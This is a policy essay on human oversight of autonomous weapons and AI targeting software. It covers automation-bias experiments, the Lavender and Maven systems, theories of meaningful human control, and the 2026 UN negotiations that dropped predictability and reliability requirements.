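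*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier experiment, the largest on a military task. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the revised directive. In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct. People changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations.

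Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of it increased. Those with the least background switched to the AI's answer about 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of people who have learned a little, which wears off as they learn more. But switching is the right choice when the AI is correct, so these rates are only loosely related to the number of errors that get through.

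In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often. The paper's tables give rates of 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the comparison group, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Cadets switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from an adviser with "extensive testing and training" and after 4.6 percent of those from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

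Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted AI more appropriately, possibly because of their training. That may be right, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets answered three years later, did better in practice (77 percent correct, against 52) and were mostly men. In the larger survey, each extra correct practice answer lowered switching by about 1 percentage point, and women switched about 3 points more often than men, so the differences in practice scores and sex probably explain only about 2 points of the gap. A bigger problem is that the cadets sensibly responded to the label "extensive testing", but in this experiment advice with that label was no more likely to be correct. An officer who receives a badly tested system with a good certificate would be in the same position.

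People seem to overtrust AI advice even when lives are at stake. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants in a simulation identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then gave them random feedback. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that bad advice may be less likely to cause a wrongful killing than a wrongful decision to hold fire.

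Experts can miss a machine's errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82 to 46. Real systems may be wrong far less often, but that could make people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these mistakes when the automation is consistently accurate.

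Better software can therefore leave the total risk unchanged. If a weapon's error rate is 2 percent and its supervisor catches 60 percent of the errors, 0.8 percent get through. If engineers halve the error rate but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20 percent, 0.8 percent still get through. (These figures are an illustration, since nobody has published catch rates for a real weapon's supervisors.)

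All these experiments test some form of human approval, using short tasks with no real victims. They provide little evidence about how well someone catches errors while watching a weapon for hours, which is the job Hawley considers hardest.

### When software suggests targets faster than people can check them

Suppose ten analysts each have eight hours to review targets that software has suggested. Together they have 80 hours, enough for half an hour on each of 160 targets. If the software suggests 1,000 targets, they have less than five minutes for each, unless the army leaves most of the suggestions unused.

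Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, argues that human approval can become a formality under this pressure. Someone signs off on every strike, so the record shows a human decision, but nobody has really judged the target. The main example is Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on their resemblance to militants and produced about 37,000 potential targets. Reviewers reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm the person's sex. At that pace, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

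Lavender is decision-support software, but Faris finds its human supervision worse than that of some far more autonomous systems. Israel's Iron Dome leaves people almost no time to intervene, but it fires at rockets, and people control it by deciding in advance where to place it and what it may shoot at.

Faris also cites reports that Israeli commanders set the number of civilian deaths they would accept by type of target, allowing up to 100 in a strike on a senior official. The law requires commanders to weigh the harm expected from each particular attack. If the reports are true, the mistake was in the limits people set, and neither checking each name for longer nor using more accurate software would have corrected it.

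The evidence for all this is fairly weak. Faris worked alone from published sources, many of them press reports. An earlier version of the study scored the systems out of 100, but Faris withdrew the scores because the evidence could not support such precision. The often-quoted figure of 90 percent accuracy for Lavender is an unverified military claim, and nobody has specified what the percentage measures. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept, but they rely on a single source. The general argument holds either way, because it assumes only that people can review a limited number of suggestions while a system can generate any number. It remains uncertain how far human approval in Gaza was nominal.

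The United States used a different system, Palantir's Maven, in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before.

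One strike that February hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported that US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

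Maven is decision-support software, so the Minab strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, and it isn't evidence of how often such weapons would hit a school. The public evidence also doesn't establish that AI caused the strike. Outdated intelligence can mislead officers who don't use AI, and if people ignored warnings, that was a human failure. But if the officials are right, human approval did not prevent a catastrophic mistake in a military whose policy calls for human judgement. More review time might not have helped, because someone who checks a target against the same outdated records will find nothing wrong with it.

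### What it takes to be in control

Philosophers have tried to explain how someone can approve a strike without controlling it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person "in the loop" may lack the information to choose well, misunderstand what the machine can do, or be able to influence only the less important parts of the process. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

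The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The Patriot failed this condition in 2003. Its users wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but its criteria for identifying missiles included a flight path that a landing jet could also follow.

The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person who designed or operated it. In Faris's summary, this person also needs suitable moral capacity and knowledge. The Tornado is a difficult case because the crew who fired had followed their training, while whoever set the broad criteria never saw the aircraft. The system's actions therefore trace back at least partly to people who were nowhere near the battery.

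Neither condition requires someone to approve each strike. Asaro and O'Connell require a human decision shortly before every attack, whereas Roorda thinks that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account explains well why the presence of a person proves little, but it is harder to use as a legal test because the two conditions don't specify how closely a system must respond to the relevant facts before anyone may use it.

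### Designs that make supervision work better

Giving supervisors an independent source of information is perhaps the best-supported improvement. The RAF inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. That judgement concerns one case, but the F/A-18 incident and the reports about Minab suggest the same.

Training probably also helps. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to distrust the system, and the West Point results are at least compatible with this. Warnings may be an easy addition. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that people warned that an AI can err take on less of its bias. Explanations are less dependable. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs made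 users verify the output, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

Faris proposes 17 measures, several of which would slow the flow of targets. An army could cap the number of suggestions per reviewer, set a minimum time for each, and have the software withhold new ones until the reviewers catch up. Faris rates these measures as highly feasible but offers no trial showing that they reduce errors, and a bored reviewer can wait out the minimum time without thinking. An army could measure their effect by mixing known false targets into the suggestions, with a safeguard to prevent strikes on them. As in weapon trials, if reviewers caught all of 300 varied and independent false targets, that would suggest a miss rate below about 1 percent for targets like those.

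Another option is to let the software block a shot but never start one. With Israel's SMASH rifle sights, the soldier chooses the target, aims and holds the trigger, and the software releases the round only when it predicts a hit. A software fault is then more likely to prevent a shot than to start an unintended attack. The sight does not check whether the target is lawful, so it will not stop a soldier who has chosen a civilian.

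Some errors are easier to prevent before the weapon reaches a battlefield. Conn and Bode argue that people have most control over a system during research, design, testing and procurement, and that those who make decisions at these stages should be accountable for their decisions. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado even if the crew noticed nothing in the one minute they had. But designers can write such criteria only for mistakes they foresee, and someone still has to catch the rest. Faris recommends a recall function for this purpose wherever communications permit. Once jamming cuts the link, only the limits people set before launch constrain a weapon still searching for targets.

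## What new international rules would require

Supporters of a treaty want international rules that oblige armies to set limits before launch and to use only weapons predictable enough for those limits to work. Opponents think existing law is enough and doubt that new rules would make armies comply more reliably. Governments argued over this clause by clause in Geneva in 2026, and by early September they had removed most of the wording on predictability.

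### From the December draft to the September report

The government experts began 2026 with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December. It would have banned the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also asked states to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for example by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of strikes. The draft did not use the words "predictable" or "reliable".

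A requirement that the weapon itself be predictable would add to a duty to anticipate its effects. Users can meet the duty to anticipate effects even with an erratic munition if they launch it over an empty desert, because there are no civilians within reach. Designers and testers would have to make the weapon predictable before anyone knew where an officer would use it.

The draft report of July 2026 included such a duty. According to the ICRC's August working paper, paragraph 32 kept the December ban, and paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged governments to keep these provisions as a baseline, although the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature.

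The experts' last session opened on 31 August, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial, machine-made transcript of the debate on 2 September. The American delegate called paragraph 32 "unclear and duplicative". The United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed a new prohibition on something that existing prohibitions already covered. It argued that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and offered a clause on testing that mentioned reliability but not predictability. Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear terms, but was willing to work on definitions. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and wanted to restore the qualifier "adequately", which the chair had just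 removed.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms. Before an attack, people have to judge from its expected effects whether it will be lawful. They can do so only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). Afterwards, investigators can hold someone accountable only if they can reconstruct what the weapon did (traceability) and explain it (explainability).

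Pakistan told the experts on 3 September that it would consider any qualifier, according to another United Nations transcript, so it was not demanding certainty, and a compromise with Türkiye on "adequately predictable" looked possible. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions of all four terms, which offered an answer to Russia's complaint. The definitions don't settle how much predictability is enough or which conditions of use are foreseeable, but armies already apply the proportionality rule even though it depends on the word "excessive", which no treaty defines.

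The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a compromise that day. It dropped "explainable" and restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". It also left out a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, in den Bosch explained that some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The United States still preferred to delete paragraph 39(c), and Israel agreed. Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

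American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours privately revising the document on the last day, according to a Washington Post report of 26 September relayed by IANS, an Indian news agency. They reportedly removed "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a duty for people to review targets identified by AI. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. The account is credible because the United States had publicly asked to delete paragraph 39(c) the day before. The public debate also shows that the two countries had some support.

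The reported duty of human review is puzzling because, under the experts' own definition, a weapon would no longer be autonomous if a person had to approve every target before a strike. The deleted clause may have resembled one in the December draft, which called for a person to assess the legal obligations raised by how the system identifies, selects and strikes targets. A commander could make that assessment before activating the weapon.

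The experts' session ran past its scheduled end on 4 September, and they adopted the report by consensus early on the 5th. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting the following week, several governments and the ICRC list what the text had lost. The last column of the table is based on their accounts and Human Rights Watch's analysis.

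| Provision | December 2025 draft | Drafts of July to 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | All four in July, no "explainable" from 3 September | No |
| Rule against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply | Yes | In July, deleted on 3 September | No |
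| Review after significant modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human involvement before the system significantly changes its mission parameters | Yes | Yes | No |

Part of the duty survived in another form. By the chair's account, the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. People can't understand those effects if they don't understand how the weapon behaves, so a lawyer could argue that the requirement restores some of what the diplomats deleted from this clause. The report also requires control and human judgement. Human Rights Watch reported that their purpose was compliance with the law of war alone. The chair described it as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider, but neither version would cover policing.

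### What the deletions changed

The report is not legally binding, so removing a clause from it does not repeal any law. At the September meeting, Panama stressed that nobody could interpret the text as incompatible with the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

Supporters and opponents both treated paragraph 32 as largely a restatement of existing law. Brazil regretted losing it for that reason, and the United States opposed it partly for the same reason. But Additional Protocol I bans attacks whose effects people cannot limit as it requires, without mentioning effects they cannot anticipate, so the ICRC has to infer the need for anticipation from the rules on attacks as a whole. Paragraph 32 would have clarified the law, without changing it much, by stating that need in a text that all 128 parties accepted, including those that never joined the Protocol.

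The Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing and technology that the relevant personnel can explain. This is consistent with the American position if the United States regards predictability as good policy but not as a separate legal duty.

### The votes of October and November 2026

In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, in which every member state has a vote, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, described it as a call "to negotiate an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, so the 163 states that voted for the resolution may not all want a treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters.

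Support had also grown within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to move forward, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number ready to negotiate at over 70 by August 2026, and Human Rights Watch put it at 76 in September. Of those 76 states, 70 were parties to the Convention, or 55 percent of its members. The Convention works by consensus, so a single state's objection can still block negotiations.

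The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The parties settled on two more years of work, in which the experts will draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak, the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had rejected "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

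This mandate goes further than the last one, which only required the experts to list elements of an instrument. It falls short of the one-year treaty negotiation that Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups had requested. The three groups accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

### Why some governments prefer rules that don't bind

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India warned against stigmatising a technology that is still developing and noted that states face different security conditions. The United States wanted experts to spend more time on how existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each state does to comply.

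Türkiye went further on the last day of the experts' session, insisting that the group's work should not become even a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. It also opposed any duty to share source code or training data. Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I and did not want to take on that treaty's obligations through a new text.

Singapore made the most persuasive argument for waiting. It agreed that many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but thought a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. It suggested that more detailed legal and technical work might first resolve some of the differences.

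Voluntary exchanges might well help, since two armies that compared their test methods could learn more about each other's weapons than they would from a treaty without inspections. But major powers don't reliably sign non-binding texts either. At a 2024 summit on responsible military AI, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a blueprint, while China abstained. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the follow-up agreement, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

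Supporters of binding rules want governments to interpret the law in the same way. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and New Zealand wants common standards that last. Some supporters would accept a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Norway proposed combining prohibitions and regulations with guidelines, and Switzerland was open to an agreement with both binding and political parts. Such a mix could work well for addressing unpredictability, because a binding clause could require states to test their weapons while experts kept updating non-binding guidance on how to test them.

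### What the mine and cluster-munition treaties achieved

Governments have twice gone outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to ban a weapon. In May 1996 the Convention's parties agreed only to restrict landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in Ottawa 14 months later, in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions after the Convention's parties could not agree to negotiate on them in 2006, and governments adopted that ban in 2008. According to CIVICUS Lens, the regulation of autonomous weapons may be following the same course as that of mines.

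More than 160 states joined the mine treaty and about 110 joined the one on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither. Members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in them almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. Casualties later rose. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and Ukraine has fired cluster munitions supplied by the United States.

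States that join a weapons treaty may also leave it, because it is hard to keep renouncing a weapon that a hostile neighbour has kept. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

States might be less likely to abandon a duty to make weapons predictable than the mine treaty, which required them to give up a weapon. Under such a duty, they could keep their autonomous weapons, and more predictable weapons would be less likely to attack their own troops. The main drawback would be the delay for testing, which could still seem too long in the middle of a war. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people is closer to the mine ban, and states would probably face the same pressure to abandon it.

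The two treaties also define the weapons they ban by how they are built. An anti-personnel mine is one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people uses nearly the same words. The cluster-munition treaty exempts a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Some exempt artillery shells release submunitions that search the ground below for a vehicle, which arguably makes them simple autonomous weapons.

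Some governments had wanted instead to exempt cluster munitions with a low failure rate, which would have been risky. Tests of the M85 bomblet had suggested that only 1 or 2 percent would fail to explode, but after Israel used M85s in Lebanon in 2006, investigators working with the aid group Norwegian People's Aid estimated that about 10 percent had failed. It would be harder to count the times an autonomous weapon nearly struck the wrong vehicle than it was for clearance workers to count unexploded bomblets on the ground.

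### Whether anyone could verify predictability

An inspector can measure a submunition's weight, but examining the outside of a drone won't reveal which objects its software will mistake for a tank. Even an inspector with the software and unlimited time would face the same problems as testers, and the state could update the software the day after the inspection.

Governments are unlikely to grant that much access anyway, as Türkiye's statement about source code suggests. A treaty would have to rely on things that outsiders can check more easily:

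- Test declarations: each state could report how many independent trials it ran, in which conditions, and whether it repeated them after changing the software. Other governments could then spot obvious gaps, such as a weapon tested only in deserts and deployed in a city.
- Software fingerprints: a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. By comparing hashes, inspectors could check whether a stored weapon carries the version that testers approved, though a matching hash wouldn't show that the version is safe.
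- Records of each attack: a treaty could oblige armies to log what the sensors detected, what the software selected and when it fired, though an army could still withhold the log.
- Limits on targets: if a treaty confined autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a strike on a civilian bus would demand an explanation even if nobody outside the army had seen the software.

Traceability is probably the most useful of the deleted terms for enforcement. Predictability concerns what people could have known before an attack, and an army accused of recklessness can usually claim that it did not foresee the failure. With a complete log, investigators could test that claim.

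States often accept rules that nobody can fully verify. The mine treaty relies mainly on annual reports by its members and on private researchers who check them, and the proportionality rule has no inspectors. A rule requiring predictability, even if it could not be fully verified, could give military lawyers firmer grounds for rejecting a weapon and give buyers a reason to demand test data before they sign a contract. But it would mostly influence governments that want to comply, since a government willing to field an erratic weapon would probably also be willing to misreport its tests.

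### Routes to a treaty

The Convention's parties could adopt a new protocol by consensus after the experts finish in 2028. Each party chooses which protocols to join, so a government could allow this one to be adopted without joining it. Opponents may still prefer to block it, because its adoption would make their own weapons look less legitimate and could influence how courts and allies interpret the general law.

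Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 that favoured negotiations in September would be enough. The conference would then have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the Convention itself, so any state could still veto it.

The General Assembly can act by majority. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could ask the Assembly to convene negotiations, or they could negotiate among themselves, as states did under Canada's leadership on landmines and Norway's on cluster munitions. Either way, a majority could restore the text deleted in September and add a ban on targeting people.

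Several governments oppose moving the talks, including some that want binding rules. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned that spreading the work across several forums would deepen divisions. The history of the mine rules weakens this objection. The 1996 restrictions stayed in force alongside the Ottawa ban, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted the restrictions but rejected the ban. Autonomous weapons could be governed by a similar pair of agreements, in which nearly all military powers accept modest duties on testing and legal review and a smaller group accepts stricter ones.

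The stricter treaty would affect outsiders mainly through trade and alliances. If 100 countries refused to buy weapons without adequate test records, exporters outside the treaty would have a commercial reason to produce those records. Members could also insist on the same standards when their forces fight beside an ally that hasn't joined. This pressure would have little effect on states that build weapons for their own use, and even less on armed groups that assemble drones from commercial parts. Rich armies could replace anti-personnel mines with other weapons, but several now plan around autonomous systems, so they will probably resist outside pressure more than they did over mines.
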